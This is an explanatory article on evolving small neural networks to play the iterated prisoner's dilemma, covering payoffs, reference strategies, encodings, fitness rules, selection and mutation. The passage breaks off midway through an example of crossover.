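# Co-evolving neural-network agents for repeated games: fitness, diversity and robustness to unfamiliar opponents

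## Repeated games and players that evolve by playing one another

Co-evolution searches for good strategies for a game by having candidate strategies play one another. A program keeps a population of players, scores each by its matches against the others, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and drops the low scorers. Over many generations the population may come to play well, but possibly only against its own members. Since the 1990s researchers have studied how often that happens and what prevents it. Much of their evidence comes from one small game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and many of the players have been small neural networks.

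### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values in two computer tournaments around 1980, and they are still the usual ones.

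Other numbers would work as long as T > R > P > S. With that ordering, a player always scores more by defecting, here 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. For the repeated game, researchers add a second condition, 2R > T + S, so that players score more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

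In a repeated game, a player can base each move on what has happened so far, so a defection now may lower the defector's later payoffs. The expected loss depends on the chance, w, that another round follows. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting when w is above 1/2. An opponent who only copies the other player's last move is easier to exploit, since a player can alternate defection and cooperation to earn 5 and 0 in turn. Against this opponent, steady cooperation is best only when w is above 2/3. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule Axelrod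 announced for that tournament, under which a match ended with probability 0.00346 after each move. This makes w about 0.997, far above both thresholds.

In theory, however, players who know how long a match will last should both defect in the last round, since nothing follows it. Their choices in the round before therefore cannot affect the last one, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people do not play long matches this way, except in the final few rounds.

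Even when w is high, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently long games have a vast number of equilibria, with almost any level of cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, note that the theorem does not predict which one a population will reach. In their simulations, 2,500 players repeatedly made small changes to their strategies in the direction that increased their payoffs most. The players ended in universal defection when they all learned at the same speed, but settled on cooperation that forgave some defections when their speeds varied. Equilibrium theory allows both outcomes, so one has to run the learning process to find out which occurs.

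### Five strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move from the history of play. Researchers throughout the field use five simple strategies as reference points. In the table, CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected in the previous round. The last two columns give average points per round in a long match without mistakes.

| Strategy | Rule | Cooperates after | Its points against always defect | Points always defect takes from it |
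|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | CC, CD, DC, DD | 0 | 5 |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | never | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move | CC, DC | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (also called Pavlov) | Cooperate first, then repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3 and change it if it earned 1 or 0 | CC, DD | 0.5 | 3 |
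| Grim | Cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect for the rest of the match | CC | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five strategies never defect first. When any two of those four meet, they cooperate and get 3 points each in every round. An observer could tell them apart only when they meet a defector or when a player makes a mistake. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players retaliate in turn for a long time, two grim players end up defecting for good, and two win-stay lose-shift players both defect once and then go back to cooperating.

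No strategy is best against everyone. If the opponents ignore the history of play, always defecting does best. If they all play grim, a player does best by never defecting. Tit for tat is the famous example of a strategy that did well anyway. It won Axelrod's first tournament, against 13 other entries and a random player, and his second, in a field of 63. Knight and colleagues got the second tournament's surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat had the highest average score but finished first in only about 63 percent of the runs, while a more elaborate relative of it won another 31 percent. When they added strategies from later decades, they found that the original field had been especially favorable to tit for tat. It came fourteenth out of fifty in the closest imitation of Axelrod's set-up among the anniversary tournaments of 2004 and 2005, according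 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Which strategies succeed in simulated evolution also depends on the conditions. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, whose work the encyclopedia entry describes, let strategies with a one-round memory and a small rate of error compete for ten million generations. Steady cooperation emerged in 90 percent of their trials, and strategies close to win-stay lose-shift dominated almost 92 percent of those cooperative populations. Bruce Linster ran similar contests among error-free strategies, and grim was generally the strategy that grew to more than half of the population. Grim probably succeeded there because its inability to recover from a mistake does no harm when no player makes one.

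### Where fitness comes from

An evolutionary algorithm represents each candidate player as a list, called the genotype, such as a string of Cs and Ds or the weights of a neural network. It begins with a population of random lists, turns each list into a player, lets the player play, and records its score, called its fitness. Players with high fitness become parents. Their children inherit the parents' lists with a few entries changed at random (mutation), and in some versions a child takes part of its list from one parent and part from another (crossover). The children replace some or all of the old population, and the procedure repeats for a set number of generations. The algorithm never examines why a player scored well, so its results depend heavily on what determines the score.

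In ordinary evolutionary optimization, a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on the rest of the population, as when every player faces the same panel of opponents. In co-evolution, fitness comes from matches against other evolving players. Chong, Tiňo and Yao, in *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, call the first kind of fitness objective and the second subjective; the second is also commonly called "relative fitness". For example, suppose a player that always defects is in a population of twenty where everyone plays everyone else. If the other nineteen are unconditional cooperators, it ranks first, averaging 5 points a round while they average about 2.8. If they are tit-for-tat players, it ranks last with the same moves, averaging little more than 1 point while they average about 2.9.

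Relative fitness is an unsteady measure, but for many problems nobody knows how to write a better one. One can always pick a panel of opponents for the prisoner's dilemma, but it is hard to pick one that represents every opponent an agent might meet. Even a simple table that prescribes a move for every possible history of three rounds can be filled in more than 10^19 ways. Relative fitness removes the need to choose a panel. However, the handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* stresses that it also removes the fixed standard, which makes it hard to judge whether a population is improving at all.

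### The hoped-for arms race

The larger hope was that co-evolving players would train one another. Nolfi and Floreano illustrate the reasoning in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* with predators chasing prey. If random predators all face one expert prey, they all score zero, and selection has no differences to act on. If they instead face a population of random prey, some of them will catch something. As predators improve, only prey that are harder to catch survive, and catching those takes better predators. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs had described this kind of escalation in nature as an arms race. For a learning system, it amounts to training that gets harder at about the rate the learner improves, without a human designing the lessons or the opponents.

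Nolfi and Floreano describe two further advantages of co-evolution. A varied set of opponents rewards general ability more than skill against one rival, and changing opponents can move a population away from a strategy that is better only than similar strategies. They note that these benefits are not guaranteed, since two populations can instead cycle through the same few strategies indefinitely.

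The prisoner's dilemma is less of an arms race than a chase is. In a chase, one side's success is the other's failure, so every improvement by one side gives the other a new problem to solve. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players each get 3 points, and neither makes the game harder for the other. Once a whole population cooperates, most of the pressure to improve is gone. Unconditional cooperators can then spread among the tit-for-tat players, because they score just as well until a defector appears.

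### One population or two

The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric. Both players have the same moves and payoffs, so a strategy can play either role, and one population playing against itself is enough. Games with different roles usually need two populations, one for each role, with selection acting separately in each.

Nolfi and Floreano evolved predator and prey robots in separate populations of 100, each with its own ranking, because a predator's genotype would be meaningless in a prey's body. Only the predator had a camera, but the prey could drive twice as fast. The predator's network took in 13 sensor readings and the prey's only 8, which made the predator's genotype 256 bits long and the prey's 176. The two populations met only in matches, where a catch scored 1 for the predator and 0 for the prey, and an escape scored the reverse.

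A game with different roles doesn't require separate populations. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money, which then triples, and the other decides whether to give some back. A designer can evolve separate populations of givers and receivers, or put instructions for both roles into each genotype and assign roles at random, which makes the game symmetric again. This choice affects cooperation. In a single population, copies of a new reciprocating strategy soon meet each other and profit from it. With two populations, the copies never meet, so a reciprocator has to find suitable partners in the other population.

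### Axelrod's experiment and the question it left

This line of work began with Axelrod's *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), which represented a strategy as 70 genes, each either C (cooperate) or D (defect). Sixty-four genes gave the move for each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an assumed history for the start of a match. A population of 20 strategies evolved for 50 generations, playing matches of 151 moves.

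At first Axelrod scored every player against a fixed set of eight entries from his second tournament, chosen because results against them accounted for 98 percent of the variance in a strategy's results against the whole field. In most of the 40 runs the population evolved something close to tit for tat. In 11 runs the typical player did substantially better than tit for tat, which no human entrant had managed. These players defected on the first move and used the reply to identify the opponent. They then exploited the one opponent that could be exploited and established cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod nonetheless declined to call them better strategies, because they were "probably not very robust in other environments".

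In ten further runs, he removed the eight opponents and had the twenty players play one another. Cooperation fell at first because early players mostly ignored what the other side did, and defection was the best response to that. After ten or twenty generations, players appeared that reciprocated cooperation. They did well with one another, and defectors could not easily exploit them. Average scores rose again. Axelrod reported how these players fared with each other, which left open how they would fare against other opponents.

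Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, also used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies in a round robin, and asked whether the results worked against a wide variety of opponents or only within their own population. Some of their populations consisted of naive cooperators that a strategy of defecting first could exploit. By then researchers had begun to replace the table of moves with a neural network. David Fogel and Paul Harrald published an early example in 1994, with networks that chose a degree of cooperation instead of either cooperating or defecting.

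Changing the representation did not settle Darwen and Yao's question, and comparing scores within a population cannot settle it either. In a population where everyone cooperates, tit for tat and always cooperate both earn 3 points a round. Against a newcomer that always defects, tit for tat loses only the first round, while always cooperate loses every round. Telling the two apart therefore requires unfamiliar opponents that neither the agents nor their ancestors met during evolution, and the result will depend on which opponents are chosen and how performance is scored. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, so it would get zero in a test that counts wins, but it came first in Axelrod's tournaments, which averaged points.

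## Writing a strategy as a small neural network

Each extra round of memory makes a table of moves like Axelrod's four times as long, so a table that covers ten rounds instead of three needs more than a million entries. A neural network computes its move from the history instead of looking it up. Twenty numbers can describe the last ten rounds, and a network with those twenty inputs and five hidden units has only 111 weights to evolve. But the network can compute only some of the strategies that the table could hold, and evolution finds some of those more easily than others.

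### A network with three weights

The smallest useful network has a single unit. Write each move as a number, +1 for cooperate and −1 for defect. The unit multiplies the opponent's last move by a weight a and the player's own last move by a weight b, then adds a constant c. The player cooperates if the total is above zero:

next move = sign(a · opponent + b · own + c)

The genotype is the list (a, b, c). The table gives the total after each possible round, with the player's own move written first. The player cooperates when the total is positive.

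| Strategy | (a, b, c) | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Grim | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Always defect | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always cooperate | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first round has no previous moves to use as input. A designer can feed in an imaginary round of mutual cooperation instead, so that tit for tat and grim correctly open by cooperating.

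Win-stay lose-shift is missing from the table because no choice of weights produces it. It cooperates only when both players made the same move in the last round (CC or DD). The totals after CC and DD, a + b + c and −a − b + c, would both have to be positive, so their sum, 2c, would be positive. The totals after CD and DC also add up to 2c, but both would have to be negative, which is a contradiction. This is the "exclusive or" problem, a standard example of something a single unit cannot compute. One unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen rules that depend only on the last round. The two exceptions are win-stay lose-shift and its opposite, which cooperates only after the moves differed.

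A hidden layer of two units is enough to solve the problem. These units pass their results to an output unit, which chooses the move. The first computes sign(opponent + own − 1), which is +1 only after CC. The second computes sign(−opponent − own − 1), which is +1 only after DD. The output unit adds the two results and a constant of 1, so the player cooperates if either hidden unit gives +1. The genotype now has nine weights.

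With longer memories, a single unit can compute a much smaller share of the possible rules. Given the last three rounds, it can compute about 15 million of the more than 10^19 rules that a table can represent. A network with enough hidden units can reproduce any table, but in the worst case it needs about as many units as the table has entries, so it is no longer more compact.

### Many genotypes, one behavior

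The three-weight network plays tit for tat whenever a is larger than |b| + |c|, as it is for the weights (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (5, 1, −2). A mutation that shifts each weight of (1, 0, 0) by up to 0.3 therefore does not change how the player behaves.

In other genotypes, a small mutation can change the strategy. The weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.98) encode grim, but the total after mutual cooperation is only 0.02. If a mutation lowers c by 0.05, that total turns negative and the player defects after every history. Among grim players, its average score falls from 3 points a round to little more than 1.

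A mutation can also change the rule without changing any move the player makes. Grim and tit for tat differ only after DC, which never occurs among players who always cooperate with one another. Selection acts on moves, so while the moves stay the same, the weights can drift toward an edge, where the next small mutation has a large effect.

Hidden layers add more duplicates. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change what the network computes, and neither does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a sign unit. With five hidden units, these two operations alone give 120 × 32 = 3,840 genotypes for the same network, which is one reason crossover between two good networks can produce a bad one.

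### What the network receives

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a network design from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of more than 200 strategies. The network has 17 inputs and one hidden layer. Twelve inputs encode six moves: the opponent's first two, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. Each move has one input for cooperation and another for defection, and both are zero if the move hasn't happened yet. Four more inputs count each player's cooperations and defections so far, and the last is the round number. Five hidden units were enough for the network to do well. With five, it has 85 connections into the hidden layer and 5 out of it.

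Each kind of input makes different strategies easy to express:

- **Recent moves.** With the opponent's last two moves, one unit can play tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Both weights are 1, and so is the constant.
- **Running totals.** A unit that subtracts the opponent's defections from its cooperations can follow the majority of its moves over the whole match. A table would need an entry for every possible history to do the same.
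- **First moves.** These let a player sort opponents by how they opened and treat them differently from then on. When Harper and colleagues trained look-up tables, the ones that included the opponent's opening moves generally did best.
- **The round number.** This lets a player act differently late in a match. If every training match has the same length, evolution could discover last-round defection even though nobody tells the players when the match will end.

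Leaving out an input can rule out a strategy. One of the four encodings in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Finocchiaro and Mathias, 2020) is an eight-row table that covers only the opponent's last three moves, so it can't play win-stay lose-shift. With cooperation coded as +1 and defection as −1, that strategy's next move is the product of the two players' last moves. A player who starts by cooperating and makes no mistakes therefore cooperates exactly when the opponent has defected an even number of times so far, and the last three moves don't reveal whether that count is even.

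Another possible input is the opponent's identity. The tournaments that Harper and colleagues ran did not allow players to identify their opponents. Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel studied players who cooperate with some individuals and cheat others. Nautilus' *Does cooperation beat cheating after all* reports that they found cooperation can emerge from this kind of recognition without special rules or genetic ties. Their simulations included populations of neural networks, according to Neuroscience News. But a player can recognize only opponents it has met, so this input can't by itself help against an unfamiliar one.

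### Memory inside the network

Running totals give a network a long memory, but the designer decides what to count. A recurrent network can evolve its own memory, because some units receive their own previous output as an input. Take a unit that starts at +1 and computes

memory = sign(opponent + previous memory − 1)

The unit's output stays at +1 until the opponent first defects, then drops to −1 permanently. A player that copies this output plays grim.

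The three-weight version of grim has no such unit and uses the player's own last move as its memory. Without mistakes, the two versions play identically. They differ when a grim player who is punishing an opponent cooperates by accident in a round when the opponent also cooperates. The three-weight network then receives CC and goes back to cooperating, while the recurrent one keeps defecting.

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let evolution decide how much memory to use. Their networks took in the two players' payoffs from the previous round. Each hidden unit computed

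h = σ(w₁ · own payoff + w₂ · opponent's payoff + v · previous h − θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The term with v was present only if the unit had a memory unit attached. Mutations could add or remove units, but a network could have at most ten hidden units and ten memory units. A player's first move had its own gene, and a player with no hidden units repeated that move for the whole match.

Using payoffs instead of moves as inputs doesn't make win-stay lose-shift any easier to represent. McNally and colleagues set R = 6, P = 2, T = 7 and S = 1. The payoff pairs after CC and DD, (6, 6) and (2, 2), average (4, 4), and so do the pairs after CD and DC, (1, 7) and (7, 1). A single unit therefore fails for the same reason as before.

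In each of ten runs, a population of fifty networks played one another over 50,000 generations. Fitness was the average payoff minus a penalty for each hidden or memory unit, so memory raised fitness only when it added more to the payoff than the penalty subtracted, which it often did. Many of the players that resembled tit for tat retaliated only after two or more defections. Many that resembled win-stay lose-shift switched to permanent defection against an opponent that almost always defected.

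### A move, a probability or a degree of cooperation

The final choice is how to turn the output into a move. So far, a total above zero has meant cooperation. McNally and colleagues instead passed the total through σ and used the result as the probability of cooperating. The weights (1, 0, 0) then give a sloppy tit for tat that cooperates 73 percent of the time after the opponent cooperates and 27 percent after a defection. With (5, 0, 0), the figures are about 99 and 1 percent. These two genotypes would behave identically if only the sign of the total counted.

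No finite weights make σ exactly 0 or 1, so these networks always make some mistakes. A network that always makes the same move can get σ very close to 0 or 1, but this is harder for one that has to switch between cooperation and defection, so it makes more mistakes. McNally and colleagues considered this realistic, since animals probably make more mistakes in complex decisions than in simple ones.

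Allowing probabilities can also change which strategy training produces. When Harper and colleagues trained a one-round table that could hold only definite moves, it learned the strategy known as grim. When the entries could be probabilities, the trained table always cooperated after CC, never after DC, 12 percent of the time after DD and 52 percent of the time after CD, so it forgave about half of the defections that occurred when it had cooperated. They trained the second table with a different search method, which may account for some of the difference. In a larger table of the same kind, 52 of the 64 trained probabilities were exactly 0 or 1, so most entries were still definite moves.

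The third option is a degree of cooperation, as in Harrald and Fogel's networks. Their 1996 experiments used perceptrons, here meaning networks with one hidden layer and no recurrent memory. The six inputs were the last three moves of each player, and the output could be anything from −1 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). In-between moves need in-between payoffs, so they used a formula:

payoff = 2.25 − 0.75 · own move + 1.75 · opponent's move

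This is the flat surface that best fits Axelrod's four payoffs, but it gives each player 3.25 instead of 3 for full mutual cooperation and 1.25 instead of 1 for full mutual defection.

Harrald and Fogel found that populations of networks with two hidden units showed no tendency to cooperate. Cooperation appeared with twenty hidden units, but it was unstable. They concluded that players need a minimum complexity before mutual cooperation can evolve in this game.

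That minimum doesn't carry over to the ordinary game, where three weights are enough for tit for tat. In-between moves allow cooperation to fade gradually, which can't happen in the two-move game. Suppose two players start with full cooperation and then each play tanh(opponent's last move), a smooth version of tit for tat. Their moves fall to 0.76, then 0.64, and after ten rounds to 0.36. If they double the weight and play tanh(2 · opponent's last move), the decline stops at about 0.96. This fading may have made cooperation harder to evolve in Harrald and Fogel's experiments, but it can't fully explain why the small networks failed, since one larger weight prevents most of it.

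### How the encoding changes what evolves

The strongest evidence that the encoding matters comes from Ashlock, Kim and Leahy (2006), in *Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*. They evolved players for the prisoner's dilemma while varying how the genotype represented a strategy. The level of cooperation ranged from 0 to more than 90 percent, depending on the representation. Whether cooperation evolves in an experiment therefore depends partly on the encoding.

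A small calculation shows one way this can happen. If a, b and c are chosen at random between −1 and 1, one network in twelve will play tit for tat, one in twelve will always defect, one in sixteen will play grim, and none will play win-stay lose-shift. If a four-entry table is filled in by tossing coins, each of the sixteen possible rules, including win-stay lose-shift, comes up one time in sixteen. The two populations therefore differ before any selection, and mutations will keep producing different mixtures of strategies in each.

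Comparing players with different encodings requires a measure that depends only on their moves. The fingerprint in the title of Ashlock and colleagues' paper is such a measure, and the Axelrod library's *Fingerprint* page explains how to compute it. The player faces a standard opponent, such as tit for tat, modified to cooperate with probability x, defect with probability y, and otherwise follow its usual rule. The fingerprint is the player's expected score for every combination of x and y.

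Against an unreliable tit for tat in a long match, always defect averages 1 + 4x points a round and always cooperate averages 3 − 3y. When x and y are both 0.1, always defect gets 1.4, always cooperate gets 2.7 and tit for tat gets 2.25. Different strategies can have the same fingerprint. The unreliable opponent will eventually defect against grim, which then defects for good, so in a long enough match grim has the same fingerprint as always defect.

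Wendy Ashlock (2007), in *Why Some Representations Are More Cooperative Than Others For Prisoner's Dilemma*, used fingerprints to look for the cause of the differences among look-up tables, neural networks and finite state machines. (Daniel Ashlock is the first author of the 2006 paper.) A finite state machine has a fixed set of internal states, and the opponent's last move determines its next move and next state. She compared the strategies each representation produced, using 12 well-known strategies as reference points.

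Chong and Yao (2005), in *Behavioral diversity, choices and noise in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that the choice of representation can strongly affect the outcome because representations generate different amounts of behavioral diversity in a population. More diverse populations were also more robust when players sometimes made mistakes. On this account, two encodings that can express the same strategies could still lead to different results if mutation produces more variety in one than in the other.

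The evidence on network size is harder to interpret. In McNally and colleagues' simulations, populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23), but their cooperation also varied more and peaked higher. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Harrald and Fogel's finding that cooperation needs larger networks, because Harrald and Fogel set the size themselves, whereas McNally and colleagues let it evolve. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was just beginning to rise from a low level, so large networks and low cooperation could occur together without one causing the other.

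Results from one encoding therefore need checking in another. Finocchiaro and Mathias used four encodings for this reason, though none was a neural network. In the later experiments on diversity, Chong and colleagues evolved look-up tables, so those results need the same check.

### Recovering the strategy from the weights

A strategy is easy to read from a look-up table but harder to read from a list of network weights. If the network uses only the last round, trying all four possible inputs reveals its whole strategy. If it uses the last three rounds, there are 64 inputs to try. A recurrent network may respond to any earlier round, so no short list of trials is certain to reveal its whole strategy.

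Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested whether a language model could work out a recurrent network's strategy from its weights alone. Each network had 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights, and its only inputs were the opponent's last move and a signal marking the first round. Each network carried out a known finite state machine, such as tit for tat or grim. A mid-sized DeepSeek language model had to write down that machine, and Crayton compared the model's answer with the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves.

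The model got the strategy right in 62 of 66 replies, and it did not need the weights to be neatly arranged. For each of six state machines, Crayton prepared one network with an orderly structure, another with the hidden units shuffled, rescaled and padded, and a third trained by gradient descent. The model was right in 16 of 18 replies for the orderly networks and in all 18 for each of the other two kinds. However, none of these networks was produced by evolution, and an evolved network may not correspond to any small state machine.

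Correcting a network was much harder. Crayton changed one output in a network that had been playing optimally, and the model restored optimal play in only 4 of 18 replies. The original change involved two weights, but the model usually changed only one.

Crayton also tried evolutionary search on the same architecture, with a fixed mix of opponents for each of twenty games. The search started with every weight at zero and could test 10,000 networks. It never found an optimal strategy. In the median game, it closed 17 percent of the gap between the better of the two constant strategies (always cooperate or always defect) and the best possible one. Picking the best familiar strategy, such as tit for tat or grim, closed about 38 percent. Starting at zero may have made the search harder than necessary, because changing a single weight then has no effect. The signal still has to pass through another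 connection whose weight is zero.

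## Running the evolution: matches, fitness, selection, mutation and crossover

To run the evolution, a designer has to decide which agents play each other, what counts as a good result, and how children differ from their parents.

### The procedure

For one population of n players, a basic version goes as follows:

1. Create n/2 networks with random weights. These are the first parents.
2. Copy each parent and change the copy's weights slightly at random. The n/2 copies are the children.
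3. Have every network play a match against every other network and against a copy of itself.
4. Add up each network's payoffs. The total is its fitness.
5. Rank all n networks, keep the top half as the next parents and delete the rest.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of generations.

Chong and colleagues used this procedure for their look-up tables, with 30 strategies, 150 rounds per match and 600 generations. Only the first two steps have to change for networks.

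Step 3 takes most of the computing time. In a full round robin, each of the n players needs n results, for a total of n². A match between two different players supplies two of these, so the program has to run n(n + 1)/2 matches, or 465 for 30 players. If the players never act at random, the program can also reuse the parents' results against one another from the previous generation, which leaves 345 matches. Either way, doubling the population roughly quadruples the work.

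With two populations, the procedure becomes:

1. Create population A with n random networks and population B with m.
2. Have every member of A play every member of B. Members of the same population never play each other.
3. Score each network by its results against the other population.
4. Rank A and B separately, and choose parents within each.
5. Refill each population with altered copies of its own parents.
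6. Repeat steps 2 to 5.

This takes n × m matches. Two populations of 15 need 225 matches, less than half as many as one population of 30, but each player meets only half as many opponents.

### One generation in numbers

Suppose always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat play ten-round matches with the usual payoffs, and each also plays a copy of itself. The first three columns of numbers show what the strategy on the left earns in a single match. The last two show its fitness in two populations.

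| Strategy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat | Fitness with one player of each kind | Fitness with four tit-for-tat players and one of each other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 150 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 | 116 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 159 |

Always defect ranks first in the small population and last in the larger one, while tit for tat moves from second to first. The strategies and the result of each pairing are the same in both populations. In the small population, always defect gets 50 of its 74 points from the one unconditional cooperator. The larger population still has only one unconditional cooperator, but its tit-for-tat players earn 30 points from each match among themselves.

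Including matches against copies also narrows always defect's lead over tit for tat in the small population, from 25 points (64 to 39) to 5 (74 to 69). Self-play guarantees a cooperative strategy a cooperative partner, which helps it most when it is rare.

### What counts as a good result

Fitness in this example is total payoff, which ranks players in the same order as mean payoff when they all play the same number of matches. Counting wins gives a different order. Always defect wins two matches in the small population and five in the larger one, and no other player wins any. In each round it gets either 5 points to its opponent's 0 or 1 point to its opponent's 1, so no opponent can outscore it. Counting wins also treats its 14–9 result against tit for tat as equal to its 50–0 result against always cooperate.

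A third rule, meant to favor strategies that are safe against everyone, scores each player by its worst match. Always defect again ranks first in both populations with 10 points, followed by tit for tat with 9 and always cooperate with 0. No strategy can guarantee more than 10, because the opponent might defect in every round. The rule therefore selects for caution and does not reward the 30 points that cooperators earn together.

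The gap between payoffs and wins is just as clear in large tournaments. Harper and colleagues ran a round robin of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Always Defect won about 162 of its 175 matches on average, and only one other strategy won as many. None of the 15 strategies with the highest payoffs was among the 15 with the most wins. Their evolved network with five hidden units came seventh by payoff, with 2.91 points a round, but won only about 43 matches.

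The scoring rule also affected which strategies evolved. Strategies trained for average payoff generally never defected first. Others were trained to maximize their chance of taking over a mixed population in the Moran process, a simple model of reproduction. Two of these evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence that lets copies recognize each other, and were among the strategies with the most wins.

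Counting wins is a reasonable measure of fitness when the aim of the game is to beat the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, it removes the reason to cooperate, so a designer who wants to study cooperation should select agents by payoff.

### Playing fewer matches

To save time, a program can have each of n networks play only k opponents, which takes about n × k matches. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) did this in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, using a duel between two simulated robots. The robots collected food to gain energy, and when they collided, the one with more energy won. The networks evolved in two populations of 256 each. Playing every pairing from both starting positions would have taken 131,072 games per generation. Instead, each network played 12 opponents from both positions, for a total of 12,288 games across the two populations, and got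 one point for each win.

Even so, a run of 500 generations took five to ten days on the computers of the time. Selecting, copying and altering the networks used less than 1 percent of the computing, and playing the games used most of the rest. At the same speed, a run that included every pairing would have taken two to four months.

Fitness depends partly on luck when it is measured against a sample of opponents. In the six-player population above, tit for tat averages 26.5 points a match and always defect averages 19.3. If each player's fitness came from one opponent drawn at random, always defect would outscore a given tit-for-tat player 31 percent of the time, mainly by drawing the cooperator. With three draws each, the figure falls to 22 percent. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore chose some of their opponents deliberately. Four were the best networks of the four strongest groups in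 the other population, and the other eight came from an archive of past champions.

### Choosing the parents

Suppose selection now acts on the six players, whose fitnesses are 159 for each of the four tit-for-tat players and 150 and 116 for the other two. If it keeps the best half, three tit-for-tat players survive and every other strategy disappears in one generation.

Tournament selection is less drastic. The program draws two players at random, copies the one with the higher fitness, and repeats this until it has enough parents. Each draw then produces tit for tat 14 times in 15 and always cooperate once in 15, when always cooperate is paired with always defect. Always defect is never copied. Drawing more players for each tournament makes selection stricter.

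A third method makes the chance of becoming a parent proportional to fitness. Always defect has a 13 percent chance at each draw, not far below the 17 percent it would have if fitness didn't matter. This method is sensitive to the size of the payoffs. Adding 2 points to every payoff would leave the ranking unchanged but raise always defect's chance to nearly 15 percent.

Many programs also copy a few of the best players, called elites, into the next generation unchanged, so that bad mutations cannot destroy the best strategy found so far. The version above does this automatically because the parents stay in the population. In *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the elite made up 20 of the 30 players, and children filled the other ten places.

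In co-evolution, selection also changes the next generation's opponents. Once always defect is gone from the example, tit for tat and always cooperate score the same. A very strict selection rule can therefore remove the opponents that let a good strategy outscore the others.

### How large a mutation should be

The usual way to mutate a network is to add to each weight a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. The standard deviation, s, sets the typical size of the change. We can calculate how mutation affects behavior for the three-weight network, which plays tit for tat when its first weight is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other two. The parent in this example has weights (1, 0, 0).

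| Step size s | Children that no longer play tit for tat |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 1 in 60 million |
| 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 2 | 80% |

If the mutation steps are too small, nearly all children play exactly as their parents did. Selection then has little variation to act on, and the program uses most of its matches to evaluate duplicates. Play still changes eventually because the weights drift: twenty-five successive steps of 0.1 spread them as widely as one step of 0.5.

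If the steps are too large, children inherit little, and the search is close to trying networks at random. With s = 2, only 20 percent of children still play tit for tat, compared with 11 percent of networks whose weights are all drawn at random from a normal distribution.

The right size for a mutation step depends on the scale of the weights. The network (10, 0, 0) also plays tit for tat, but needs steps ten times as large for the same effect. Some designs therefore put the step size in the genotype, so that it evolves along with the weights. Stanley and Miikkulainen mixed small and large changes. Each network had an 80 percent chance of mutating, and each weight in a mutating network had a 90 percent chance of a shift drawn from a uniform distribution and a 10 percent chance of a new random value. In a network with ten connections, about two thirds of such mutations replace at least one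 weight.

Other encodings have a mutation rate instead of a step size. In Chong and colleagues' basic runs, each of a table's 17 entries had a 5 percent chance of changing, so 42 percent of the children were exact copies. In *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the players were finite state machines written as strings of bits. Each bit had a 0.5 percent chance of flipping, but one flipped bit could produce a player that behaved completely differently from its parents and could invade a settled population.

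### Why crossover can break a network

In the simplest version of crossover, the program cuts both parents' lists at the same point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. This works well for look-up tables because a given entry covers the same history in both parents, whereas hidden units in the same position in two networks can have different functions.

In the nine-weight network for win-stay lose-shift, one hidden unit detects CC and the other DD, and either can trigger cooperation. Suppose one parent lists the CC unit first and the other lists the DD unit first. The two parents play identically, but a cut between the hidden units produces these children:

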